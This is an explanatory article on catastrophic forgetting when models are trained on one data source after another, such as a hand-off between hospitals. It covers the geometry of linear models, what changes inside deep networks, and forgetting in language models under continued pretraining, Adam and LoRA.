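Real sources have many inputs, so two sources have several angles between them, called *principal angles*. The first is the smallest angle between any direction that the first source's inputs span and any direction that the second's span. Each later one is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The paper proves that a model is safe from forgetting, whatever the answers are, exactly when every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees. One such case is a second hospital whose inputs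 cover every direction the first one's did and some new ones. An earlier analysis by Doan and colleagues suggested that more similar sources carry a greater risk of forgetting, but the 2022 paper attributes this to a loose upper bound, which allows for forgetting where none occurs.

Whether forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity depends on how many spare weights the model has. In *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) made a second source by randomly rotating the first one's inputs within a fraction $\alpha$ of the dimensions and keeping the answers the same. When the weights vastly outnumber the independent inputs, the worst-case expected forgetting is $\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2$. This peaks at 0.0625 when half of the dimensions rotate, and a complete rotation causes no forgetting. When there are only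 as many weights as independent inputs, the worst-case expected forgetting is $2\alpha$, so it grows as the sources become more different. A complete rotation then leaves the model with twice the loss of one that always answers zero. This happens because each source determines every weight by itself, so the model ends up with the same weights as if it had trained on the second source alone. A small neural network trained on images with shuffled pixels showed the same two patterns.

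The angle result may not extend to every kind of learning. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no statistically significant effect of task similarity by itself on programs that learn by trial and error. Its data suggest that similarity and task complexity act together.

### A bad order of many sources

Forgetting has a small upper bound with two sources but can be far worse over a long chain of them. If a model has two weights and each source has one input, the weights that fit a source form a line. These lines all cross at $w^*$, because $w^*$ fits every source. Training on the next source moves the weights perpendicularly onto that source's line.

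Suppose the starting weights lie on the first source's line, at distance 1 from $w^*$, and the last source's line is at right angles to the first. A hand-off directly from the first source to the last would land exactly on $w^*$. Suppose instead that 89 other sources come between them, each with its line turned one degree further than the one before. Each hand-off then multiplies the distance to $w^*$ by only $\cos 1° \approx 0.99985$, so after 90 of them about 97% of the squared distance remains. The weights move around $w^*$ and end on the last line, almost as far from $w^*$ as they started. The squared error at the first source has risen from 0 to 0.97.

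In this sequence, the average over all the sources is only about half as large, because the later sources' lines are close to the last one. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* raises the average by placing most of the sources' lines near the first and spreading the rest over the remaining angle. With $k$ sources, the average squared error then falls short of 1, the largest value possible for data and true weights of this size, by at most a constant multiple of $1/\sqrt{k}$. So the worst case approaches complete forgetting as sources are added, even though one set of weights fits them all.

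The paper's recipe guarantees an average squared error above 0.9 only with 7,201 sources, more than any group of hospitals will have. But ten sources are enough to cause serious forgetting. If five share the first line and five more follow at steps of 18 degrees, the same geometry gives an average of 0.42 over the ten. The harm comes from gradual drift, in which each source closely resembles the one before it but the last is nothing like the first. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) builds a similar sequence for models that sort examples into two classes, and forgetting does not fade there either as the number of sources grows.

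Such a sequence needs an unlucky order. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) prove in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* that when the order is random, expected forgetting shrinks toward zero as sources are added, even if the model visits each only once. For $k$ random hand-offs, *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) gives a bound on expected forgetting that is proportional to $1/k$.

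One way to choose the order is to send the model wherever it will move the most, because, by Pythagoras' theorem again, each hand-off reduces the squared distance to $w^*$ by the square of the length of the move. Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, tested this rule on synthetic regression problems and on 50 two-class image problems, and it beat a random order on both. Applying it requires testing the current model at every remaining source, although a rougher version that checked 1% of the data did about as well. But Tsipory and colleagues also constructed sources on which the rule fails. With $d$ weights and $d-1$ sources, a single pass in this order leaves an average loss of at least $1/8 - 1/(4d)$, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, so the loss does not shrink toward zero as sources are added.

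The choice of last source also matters because the weights finish on its line, and the errors on the other sources depend on the angles between that line and theirs. If two last sources would leave the weights equally far from $w^*$, the one that resembles the others more gives the lower average loss. A hospital with unusual patients is therefore a poor choice for the last source.

### Sources that contradict each other

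So far we have assumed that a single set of weights can fit every source. Evron and colleagues defend this assumption as reasonable for models with far more weights than data, but note that it excludes cases where a new source contradicts an old one and forgetting the old answers might even be desirable.

Real sources can contradict each other. Suppose experts at two hospitals outline tumours by different conventions, so that the same input (1, 0) has the label 1 at source 1 and 3 at source 2. A model trained at source 1 and then at source 2 will answer 3, with a squared error of 4 at source 1 and 0 at source 2. A model trained on the pooled data would answer 2, with a squared error of 1 at each source. No weights bring both errors to zero. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) states more generally that a model cannot learn sources in sequence without forgetting if no single setting of the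 weights is best for all of them.

The best any method can do then is compromise. In *PMF-CL*, Nair, Eryilmaz and Liu (2026) look for *Pareto-optimal* weights, meaning that no other weights would lower the loss at one source without raising it at another. In the tumour example, every answer from 1 to 3 is Pareto-optimal, including the 3 that the hand-off produces, so Pareto-optimality cannot settle how much each source should count. If each counts in proportion to its number of examples, the result is the same as pooled training. A plain hand-off trained to convergence counts only the last source. For linear models, Nair and colleagues can reach the pooled result whatever the order of the sources by carrying along a summary of the earlier losses, but the size of that summary grows with the square of the number of weights.

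When training does not reach a perfect fit, later sources still count for more. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) derives upper bounds on forgetting that rise with the squared distance between two sources' best weights. For sufficiently well-behaved losses, each source trained after those two shrinks that distance's contribution to the bound by a constant factor. This fits the bias toward the last hospital that Sheller and colleagues saw on the brain scans, though an upper bound only limits how bad forgetting could get.

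### Stopping early, and models that are not linear

The projection argument also assumes that each source trains until its error is zero. If training at source 2 in the worked example stops two-thirds of the way, the weights are about (1.33, 0.33), and the squared errors at the two sources add up to 0.17, compared with 0.25 after complete training. But the loss at source 2 gives no sign of this stopping point, because it keeps falling until training is complete. The single-hospital retinal models of Chang and colleagues were far from a perfect fit and misclassified many of their own training patients, so a visit to one hospital probably moved the weights less far than a projection would.

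Linearity is the hardest assumption to defend. It holds approximately for extremely wide networks, whose outputs change almost linearly with the weights during training, but not for most networks in use. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) extends the projection picture to networks of any depth in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant, as in many standard networks without bias terms. If training on each source very slightly penalizes moving away from the starting weights, it still brings the model to the nearest weights that fit that source, ignoring the overall scale of the weights. However, the set of weights that fit can be curved or broken into pieces in a deep network, whereas in a linear model it is flat or at least convex, without dents or gaps.

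This allows a worse failure than any that two sources can cause in a linear model. In the construction, the model has four parameters, $u_1, u_2, v_1, v_2$, and multiplies the $i$-th number in the input by $u_i^2 - v_i^2$. Source 1's input is close to (1/9, 1), source 2's is close to (1/9, −1), and both belong to the positive class. A model that relied on the first number would classify both correctly. But that number is small, so the shortest move that fits source 1 raises $u_2$ instead, and the shortest move that then fits source 2 counteracts this by changing $u_2$ and $v_2$. The parameters $u_1$ and $v_1$ stay at zero. However many times training alternates between the sources, the model finishes each visit with one of the two examples misclassified. A linear model would also move the weight on the first number slightly at each visit, and those small moves would add up to a solution.

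Schliserman and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result for networks whose output changes smoothly with the weights. If the model starts close enough to weights that fit all the sources, training on the sources repeatedly, in a fixed cycle or a random order, brings it to such weights. They suggest that large pretrained models may start this close, because these models often have a small loss on a new task before any further training.

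## What changes inside a deep network

The linear model has a single layer of weights, so any change to them directly changes its answers. A deep network has many layers. The hidden layers turn an input, such as a brain scan, into a list of numbers called the input's *representation*, and the output layer turns that list into one score per class. Training at the next source changes all the layers, but by different amounts, and some of the damage is far easier to repair than the rest.

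### Classes that the next source lacks

Most classifiers convert their scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function. If $z_c$ is the score of class $c$, its probability is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The usual loss, *cross-entropy*, is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. In terms of the scores, that is

$$L = -z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Only the correct class's score enters the first term, but every class's score enters the second. The gradient for a score is therefore $p_c - 1$ if $c$ is the correct class and $p_c$ if it is not. If a source has examples of a class, training pushes that class's score up on those examples and down on all the others. If it has none, the gradient is always $p_c$, which is positive, so training pushes the score down on every example. Legate, Caccia and Belilovsky (2023), in *Re-weighted Softmax Cross-Entropy to Control Forgetting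 in Federated Learning*, note that the second term encourages a model never to predict the classes a source lacks, and they propose a change to the loss for parallel training.

Suppose the representation of a brain scan has two numbers. The first is 1 for everybody, and the second is 1 for patients with Parkinson's disease and 0 for healthy people. The output weights are (1, −2) for "healthy" and (−1, 2) for "Parkinson's", so the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.88 in both groups. Training then moves to one of the centres in the data of Souza and colleagues that supplied only patients with Parkinson's. Each training step there subtracts a multiple of (1, 1) from the "healthy" weights and adds the same amount to the "Parkinson's" weights. The first number is also 1 in healthy people, so their "healthy" score falls too. With a learning rate of 0.1, the gap between the "healthy"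 and "Parkinson's" scores on a healthy person's scan halves after about 120 steps and disappears after about 1,000. After that the model labels everybody as having Parkinson's, while the loss at the centre keeps falling.

The second half of that lead takes seven times as long to disappear as the first, because the push is proportional to $p_c$, the probability the model gives the absent class, which shrinks during training. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) compare cross-entropy with a squared-error loss, where the push depends on the absent class's raw score instead. They expect cross-entropy to cause milder forgetting, provided the model separates the classes well. They also show that the push reaches the hidden layers, where it moves the representation of the current examples away from the absent class's output weights.

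The same effect probably contributes to the large swings in accuracy in some cyclic hand-offs. *Cyclical Weight Consolidation* describes a cyclic hand-off among four dissimilar sites in which accuracy on a site's own test data reached up to 100% after the model trained there, then dropped to a very low level once it trained at the next site. In a language model every possible next token is a class, so the same pressure applies to tokens that are rare in the new text.

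### Which layers move

Comparing the weights before and after a hand-off reveals little, because very different weights can compute the same function. Researchers therefore run the same old examples through both versions of the network and compare the representations at each layer. A common measure is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). If $X$ and $Y$ hold a layer's outputs before and after, with one row per example and each column shifted to have mean zero, then

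$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two representations differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

A *linear probe* tests whether a layer still contains the information needed for the old task. The researcher freezes the network, trains a new linear classifier on the layer's outputs with labelled examples from the old task, and measures its accuracy on held-out examples. High accuracy shows that a linear classifier can use the information in the layer, but not that the network itself does.

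In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained three types of image network on five classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and then on the other five. Using CKA, they found that layers near the input hardly changed during the second task, while layers near the output changed a lot. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task barely reduced accuracy on it, so learning it required little change to those layers. After the second task, resetting the highest layers to their weights from the end of the first task recovered much of the lost first-task accuracy, while resetting the lowest layers recovered far less. Each task had its own output layer, which was not among the layers reset, so the absent-class gradient cannot explain this loss.

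The same pattern appeared in a test closer to a change of hospital, where the labels stayed the same and only the kinds of image behind them changed. In one run, the network first learned six broad categories, and then a second data set replaced the species in two of them, medium-sized and small mammals. Of the four unchanged categories, the network forgot large carnivores most. Evidently the forgetting spread to the category that most resembled the changed ones, although its own images were the same as before.

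Later studies mostly agree about the upper layers, but their findings for the lower layers are more complicated. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) trained an 18-layer ResNet on 100 classes of photographs, ten classes at a time. The table gives probe accuracy for the first ten classes.

| Part of the network | After the first group | After all ten groups |
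|---|---|---|
| Block 1 (nearest the input) | 0.645 | 0.667 |
| Block 2 | 0.640 | 0.663 |
| Block 3 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Block 4 (nearest the output) | 0.616 | 0.468 |

The lower blocks became slightly better at distinguishing the first ten classes, but this does not necessarily mean they retained anything from training on those classes. Early layers detect edges and textures, which a network can also learn from the other 90 classes, so a network that had never seen the first ten might score about as well on this test.

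These experiments all use photographs from a single collection. A new scanner changes the brightness and texture of every image, so it might disturb the early layers more than a new set of animals does.

### Capacity and readout

CKA and probes describe a whole layer at a time. Masip and colleagues instead follow individual *features*, by which they mean single patterns such as a curved edge or a patch of grass. They assume, as much work on the inner workings of networks does, that a layer encodes each feature as a direction in the space of its outputs. The length of the feature's vector $\phi_i$ is the strength of the encoding. Networks usually encode more features than a layer has dimensions, so the directions overlap, and reading one feature picks up noise from others. The *allocated capacity* of a feature measures how cleanly the layer encodes it:

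$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2}$$

A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. If two equally strong features lie 45 degrees apart, each has a capacity of 0.67. If one of them then fades to half its strength, its capacity drops to 0.33.

Further training can rotate a feature's vector or change its length. Either change can reduce the feature's capacity, and later layers cannot recover what the layer no longer encodes cleanly. But a feature can also keep its full capacity and be misread. If its vector turns or grows while the weights that read it stay the same, the next layer gets the wrong signal, which new readout weights would correct.

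Their toy model has a layer that encodes known features and a set of output weights $w$ that reads them. With a squared-error loss, a training step on new data changes feature $i$ by

$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y - y)\,f_i(x)\big]\,w$$

where $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the feature is present in the input, $\hat y$ is the model's answer and $y$ the right one. A feature that never occurs in the new data has $f_i = 0$, so its vector does not move, unless the optimiser uses *weight decay*, which shrinks all weights a little at every step. A feature that does occur moves along $w$, whatever it meant for the earlier task.

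Masip and colleagues trained the model on five tasks in turn, with 80 features sharing 20 dimensions. Tasks that used separate features caused almost no forgetting. When all the features occurred in every task, forgetting depended on what they meant for the answers. On a scale where 1 is complete forgetting, it was 0.21 if they meant the same thing in each task, 0.33 if they meant the opposite, and 0.36 if their meanings were unrelated. The 0.21 was purely a readout failure. The new task had strengthened the shared features, so the old output weights, set for weaker ones, no longer suited them, while a newly trained probe lost almost nothing.

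Adding layers made forgetting worse, even though the new layers were linear and so the deeper model could represent no more functions than the shallow one. When the tasks shared features but used them differently, the deeper models lost nearly all of their capacity for the old tasks. They also forgot some when the tasks used separate features, apparently because the feature vectors had changed length. Masip and colleagues suggest that a feature in a deep network depends on every layer before it, so an update to any of those layers can weaken it.

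They then studied a real network, a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 two classes at a time, with a separate output layer for each pair. They found its features with a *crosscoder*, a second network that describes the activity of several versions of a model using one shared list of features. For each task, they followed the five features that mattered most. As accuracy fell, the overlap between features stayed largely stable, but the features' vectors became shorter and the old output weights no longer matched them. To find out which change lowered accuracy, they rebuilt each task's output weights to fit the features' new directions. This restored accuracy on the first task but hardly helped with the others, which suggests that the shorter vectors were the main cause. Overlap contributed more in a version with one output layer for all ten classes.

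Masip and colleagues found that the two lower layers they checked had gained capacity by the end, whereas Ramasesh and colleagues found that lower layers stayed about the same. Masip and colleagues call their result tentative because it comes from one small network and crosscoders only approximate the features a network uses.

### What travels with the weights

A hand-off can also carry over numbers other than weights. *Batch normalisation*, a standard part of ResNets and many other image networks, rescales each unit's outputs during training to have mean 0 and variance 1 within every batch. A prediction for a single patient has no batch, so the network instead uses running averages of the means and variances from training. After each batch, the new average is typically 90% of the old average plus 10% of the batch's value. One epoch over 1,500 patients in batches of 32 takes 47 batches, after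 which all the earlier hospitals together account for 0.7% of the average.

Suppose a unit's outputs average 0 at hospital A and 4 at hospital D, with a variance of 1 at each. Pooled data would have a mean of 2 and a variance of 5, because the gap between the hospitals adds to the spread. Rescaling with those values would put a typical patient from A at −0.89. After training at D, the model instead subtracts 4 and divides by 1, which puts the same patient at −4, far outside the range the next layer has learned to handle. Accuracy at A can therefore collapse even if the weights are still good for its patients. Hospital A could repair this without labels by running its scans through the network and recomputing the averages.

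*Overcoming the Challenges of Batch Normalization in Federated Learning* (2024) shows that sites working in parallel can avoid the problem, because a server can combine their means and variances into exactly the figures that pooled training would produce. Alternatively, each site can keep its own normalisation layers. In the parallel experiments of *FedMamba-ChebKAN*, this raised accuracy from 85.7% to 98.0% on a machine-fault data set split among 12 sites, but made almost no difference on a second data set. Transformers mostly normalise each example by itself and store no running averages, so most language models do not have this problem.

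Optimisers also have a memory. With *momentum*, each update is a decaying sum of past gradients:

$$v \leftarrow 0.9\,v + \nabla L(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta v$$

If a hospital sends the momentum $v$ along with the weights, its past gradients keep moving the weights at the next hospital. Even if every gradient there were zero, the weights would move another nine times as far as they did in the last update before the hand-off. Adam, the most common optimiser for large networks, also stores a running average of each weight's squared gradients and takes larger steps where that average is small. A weight that hardly mattered at one hospital can therefore move too far at the next, until the average adjusts.

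Resetting the optimiser at each stop avoids this. *Local Adaptivity in Federated Learning* (2021) resets it at the start of every parallel round, partly because also sending the optimiser's state would double or triple the traffic. But a reset discards useful information. *Q-LocalAdam* (2026) compared resetting with letting each of five sites keep its own state between rounds, on very uneven data ($\alpha = 0.1$). Sites that kept their state learned more slowly for the first 30 rounds, when the stored momentum conflicted with their data, but they had overtaken the resetting sites by round 50 and finished 5.7 points ahead with ordinary Adam. That was a single run, and a compressed version of the optimiser did about equally well with or without resets. A third approach, described in *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021), gives every site the same optimiser state and holds it fixed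 during local training.

In a cyclic hand-off, each site could also keep its own state between visits, though the weights would have passed through every other site in the meantime. In a single pass, no site has an earlier state of its own, so it can only start with the previous site's state or with none.

### Erased or out of reach

When accuracy on hospital A's patients falls, later training may have destroyed what the network learned there, or only left the output layer unable to use it. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) call a drop in the network's own accuracy *shallow* forgetting and a drop in the accuracy of a linear probe trained on its features *deep* forgetting. The gap between the two was large when all tasks shared one output layer, as hospitals with a common diagnosis would, and much smaller when each task had its own. Networks that started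 from pretrained weights had almost no deep forgetting. But when the labels stayed the same and the inputs changed, as is usual in a hand-off between hospitals, deep forgetting was about as high as with new classes.

In Trivedi and Melwani's network, accuracy on the first ten classes fell from 0.548 to exactly zero. Training a new output layer on those classes, with every other layer frozen, restored it to 0.415, about three-quarters of the original. But this repair needs the old data, so in a hand-off only the old hospital could do it, and the result would suit that hospital rather than all of them.

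In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on individual visual patterns. They extracted the patterns with a sparse autoencoder, which, like a crosscoder, breaks a layer's output down into many rarely active units. After further training, many of the old patterns no longer appeared. A large share came back when they applied a single linear map, fitted on old images, that realigned the new representation with the old one. As the network trained on more tasks, more patterns disappeared and the map tended to recover a slightly smaller share of them.

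A high probe score can still mislead, because a network may have learned the relevant patterns from other data. Relearning speed allows a fairer comparison. Psychologists call it *savings* when people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, and *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) notes that the same measure helped qualify the early reports of catastrophic forgetting in neural networks. The choice of comparison still matters, because a network that relearns German faster than it first learned it may simply have become better at processing speech.

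Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognisers on German, then switched them abruptly to French. The models' German fell to the level of a model that ignores the sound altogether. When retrained on German, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had only learned French, and in 12.8% fewer than models that had learned English and then French. Replacing the lowest four of the twelve encoder layers with those of a French-only model shrank the advantage most, so much of the surviving knowledge was in the layers closest to the sound. This is evidence of retained knowledge, but only a modest amount, since the models still needed about six-sevenths as much training as models new to German.

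A model sometimes recovers old knowledge without training on the old data again. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a language model's lost mathematical skill came back after training on answer format alone. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues explain how this can happen with facts. They taught a transformer about two groups of fictitious people, drawing each group's home towns, employers and other details from a separate set of possible answers. Then they trained it only on new people whose details came from the second set. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and later declined slowly.

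The collapse resembles the absent-class effect, but it happens inside the network. None of the new answers came from the first set, so training moved the internal representations of all the facts in one common direction, toward the second set. The old facts kept their positions relative to one another. Once the model had learned each new fact individually, the common shift got in the way, because the normalisation before the output layer fixes the overall size of the representation and a large shift leaves less room for the details. Further training therefore reversed the shift. Subtracting the shift from the output scores eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline, which came from small, fact-specific changes that kept accumulating.

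The same experiment was repeated with OLMo 2 1B, an openly available language model, using facts it already knew. Recall again recovered when the new facts were about invented people with random answers, but not when they were about real products and their makers. A product's type partly predicts its type of manufacturer, so the common shift stayed useful and training did not undo it. Even then, removing the single strongest component of the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

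Knowledge that a network retains but no longer has access to can disappear later. Lanzillotta and colleagues show that once training has converged, what remains of an old class lies in directions the current task does not use, where weight decay steadily shrinks it. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, its average strength halves about every 14,000 steps.

As long as knowledge from earlier data remains in the weights, it is also available to anyone who has them. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* cites work in which knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model returned after brief training on loosely related data. So if the final model performs poorly on a hospital's patients, the hospital cannot assume that the model no longer contains information about them.

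## Language models trained on one corpus and then another

Most of the networks in the experiments so far were small, and many started from scratch. A company that receives a language model today usually gets one already trained on trillions of *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and adds far less text of its own. Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this much earlier training protects a model from forgetting mainly when the new text repeats much of the old.

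Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, continued pretraining six open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on web pages collected after each model's original data cutoff. Average accuracy on thirteen standard tests moved by no more than 0.01 for any model, and five of the six became better at questions about news from before the cutoff. The researchers attribute this mainly to repeated text, since only 30–40% of the web addresses in the new collections had never appeared in an earlier one. Some losses don't show up in the averages. On true/false questions about the earlier news, the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 got 26.0% newly right and 9.3% newly wrong, though some of these changes are probably due to guessing.

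Two companies' private documents probably overlap much less than two collections of web pages do.

### Tokens that the new text seldom contains

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, studied a case with little overlap. They trained each of eight open language models, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion weights, on 40 million tokens of Korean without mixing in any old data. They measured forgetting as the average rise in loss, in *nats*, on English text and computer code. A rise of 0.69 nats halves the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token.

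To find out which weights were responsible for the forgetting, the researchers trained each of the six models with up to about 1.4 billion weights normally and recorded how large each weight's gradients usually were. Then they repeated the training with one group of weights frozen and measured how much less the model forgot. In five of the models, the important group was in the *output embeddings*, the last layer, which has one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients removed 31–51% of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing input embeddings or middle-layer weights with equally small gradients changed forgetting by less than 3%. Few middle-layer weights have such small gradients, so the researchers also froze as many middle-layer weights as output weights, which removed at most 12% of the forgetting.

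The absent-class effect and the optimiser together cause this. Korean text hardly ever contains the English word "harbour", so training pushes that word's score down at almost every position and almost never pushes it back up. But each push is proportional to the probability the model gives the word, which may be one in a million, so plain gradient descent would barely move the word's row.

Adam, however, changes a weight by

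$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

Leaving out weight decay, Adam changes a weight at each step by $-\eta\,\hat m/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, $\hat v$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, normally $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. Suppose "harbour" is absent from the new corpus and a weight in its row has a gradient of $10^{-7}$ at every step. Then $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ are both $10^{-7}$, and the step is $0.91\eta$. If the gradient were a hundred times larger, the step would be $0.999\eta$. Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ cancels the size of the gradient, so the length of the step depends mainly on whether the gradient keeps the same sign. A gradient that keeps changing sign gives a short step, because its positive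 and negative values cancel in $\hat m$ but not in $\hat v$. The rows of absent tokens get small gradients with a consistent sign, so Adam moves them almost as fast as it moves weights with much larger gradients.

Han and colleagues therefore raised $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$, but only for the output layer. In the example, this cuts the step from 0.91 to 0.001 times the learning rate. The table shows the results after training on Korean. The last column shows how much the improvement in loss on Korean text changed.

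| Model | Rise in loss, ordinary Adam | Rise in loss, larger $\epsilon$ | Forgetting removed | Change in Korean learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 1.448 | 0.388 | 73.2% | +9.9% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.664 | 0.373 | 43.8% | +10.9% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.629 | 0.202 | 67.9% | +5.4% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.361 | 0.187 | 48.1% | +0.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.473 | 0.261 | 44.8% | +2.2% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1.137 | 0.689 | 39.4% | +1.8% |
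| Pythia 6.9B | 0.109 | 0.044 | 60.2% | +0.8% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.101 | 0.035 | 65.3% | +1.1% |

In seven of the eight models, the change removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting. The researchers leave the smallest model out of that range because it collapsed at the learning rate chosen for it, so its row comes from a lower rate. The result for Pythia 410M is fragile. When they ran that model six times instead of three, two of the runs went badly, so the average reduction fell to 32.7% and the model learned 7% less Korean than with ordinary Adam.

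The larger $\epsilon$ has to be used during training. Editing the drifted rows afterwards recovered less than 5% of the loss, although Palit and colleagues had undone a similar shared shift by subtracting it from a model's output scores. Han and colleagues suggest that the rows also acquire small changes during training that compensate for the drift, and that editing the rows disturbs these changes.

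Forgetting can be partly predicted from the share of positions in old text whose correct token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new corpus. For Pythia 410M, this share was 34% when the new corpus was mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean, and the loss on old text rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 nats respectively. The three corpora ranked in the same order for the two other models checked, but the share did not reliably predict differences in forgetting between models.

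The larger $\epsilon$ prevents much less forgetting when the new text uses the same vocabulary as the old. When three of the models were trained on English instructions, it removed only 6–15% of the forgetting. Freezing part of the middle layers removed more, but it reduced what the models learned by 4–15%. Two hospitals that write their notes in the same language are closer to this case than to the Korean one.

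### Size, pretraining and learning rate

Larger models forget less of their pretraining, and more new text makes any model forget more. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, put numbers on both effects. They took five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights and trained them further on 12 kinds of text, in amounts from 300,000 to 30 million tokens. They evaluated each model at the point where its loss on held-out text of the new kind was lowest. Without any old data in the mix, the loss on pretraining text afterwards follows the formula

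$$L = L_0 + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{N^{\alpha}} + E$$

where $L_0$ is the loss before the further training, $D$ is the number of new tokens and $N$ is the number of weights. The researchers fitted the other constants separately for each kind of text. For scientific papers, $\alpha$ is 0.74 and $\beta$ is 0.30, so ten times as much new text doubles the middle term, while ten times as many weights cut it to less than a fifth. By this formula, 30 million tokens of scientific papers raise the loss by about 0.7 nats in the smallest model and 0.1 in the largest. Encyclopaedia articles resemble the pretraining text more, and for them $\beta$ is only 0.10. The smallest models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining. Bethune's larger models had also pretrained on proportionally more text, so the formula does not separate size from the amount of pretraining.

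Forgetting may also take more training to appear in a large model. Han and colleagues trained their two largest models on 160 million tokens of Korean instead of 40 million. With the longer training, the rise in loss grew from 0.24 to 0.31 nats in Pythia 6.9B and from 0.04 to 0.08 nats in Pythia 12B.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) describes models that improved with longer pretraining but then performed worse after *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a narrower task. One explanation is that the model runs out of capacity. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained two copies of a tiny model with 6 million weights, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000, and then trained both on Spanish. With a penalty for changing its old outputs, the lightly trained copy improved at Spanish without getting worse at English,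 while the heavily trained copy could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. When models of different sizes started from the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less.

The learning rate affects forgetting even when the model and the data stay the same, so capacity cannot be the whole explanation. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with a billion weights each at a range of learning rates and compared them once they fitted the new data equally well. The models trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability. To explain this, the researchers measured the angle between each model's representations before and after training. The angle grows in proportion to the length of a step, but each increase in length lowers the loss on the new data by less. Many short steps can therefore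 reach the same loss with less rotation than a few long ones. The learning rate also offers a second explanation for overtraining, because developers usually lower it toward the end of pretraining, which can leave the model where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply.

Lowering the learning rate requires no access to the other sources' data, but it takes more computing time. Marek and colleagues found that the number of steps needed to reach a given loss is inversely proportional to the learning rate, and that below a certain rate the model takes longer to train without forgetting any less. Öncel and colleagues found that the best rate for acquiring new facts differed about tenfold from the best rate for keeping general ability.

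### Low-rank adapters

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) is a popular way to fine-tune large models cheaply. It freezes a layer's weight matrix $W$ and learns an addition to it, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the *rank* is 16, $B$ and $A$ together have about 131,000 numbers to train, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Because training can change the model in fewer ways, LoRA seems likely to protect against forgetting. In 2024, Biderman and colleagues concluded that it learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning.

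*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that when BERT, an older language model, learned a sequence of tasks, average forgetting was 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. But full fine-tuning gave higher final accuracy over all the tasks, at 64.5% against 59.5%. A model can forget little simply because it learned little, so it is more useful to compare models that have learned the same amount.

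LoRA's advantage in forgetting mostly disappears when LoRA and full fine-tuning have learned the same amount. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, trained GPT-2 with many learning rates and saved it at many points during training. For every LoRA version, they found a fully fine-tuned version that had forgotten less and learned at least as much, provided that fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pretraining. Results on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights were similar. The three also reproduced the 2024 result by comparing the two methods only at the learning rate at which each learned most. Full fine-tuning can likewise learn less and forget less at a lower learning rate.

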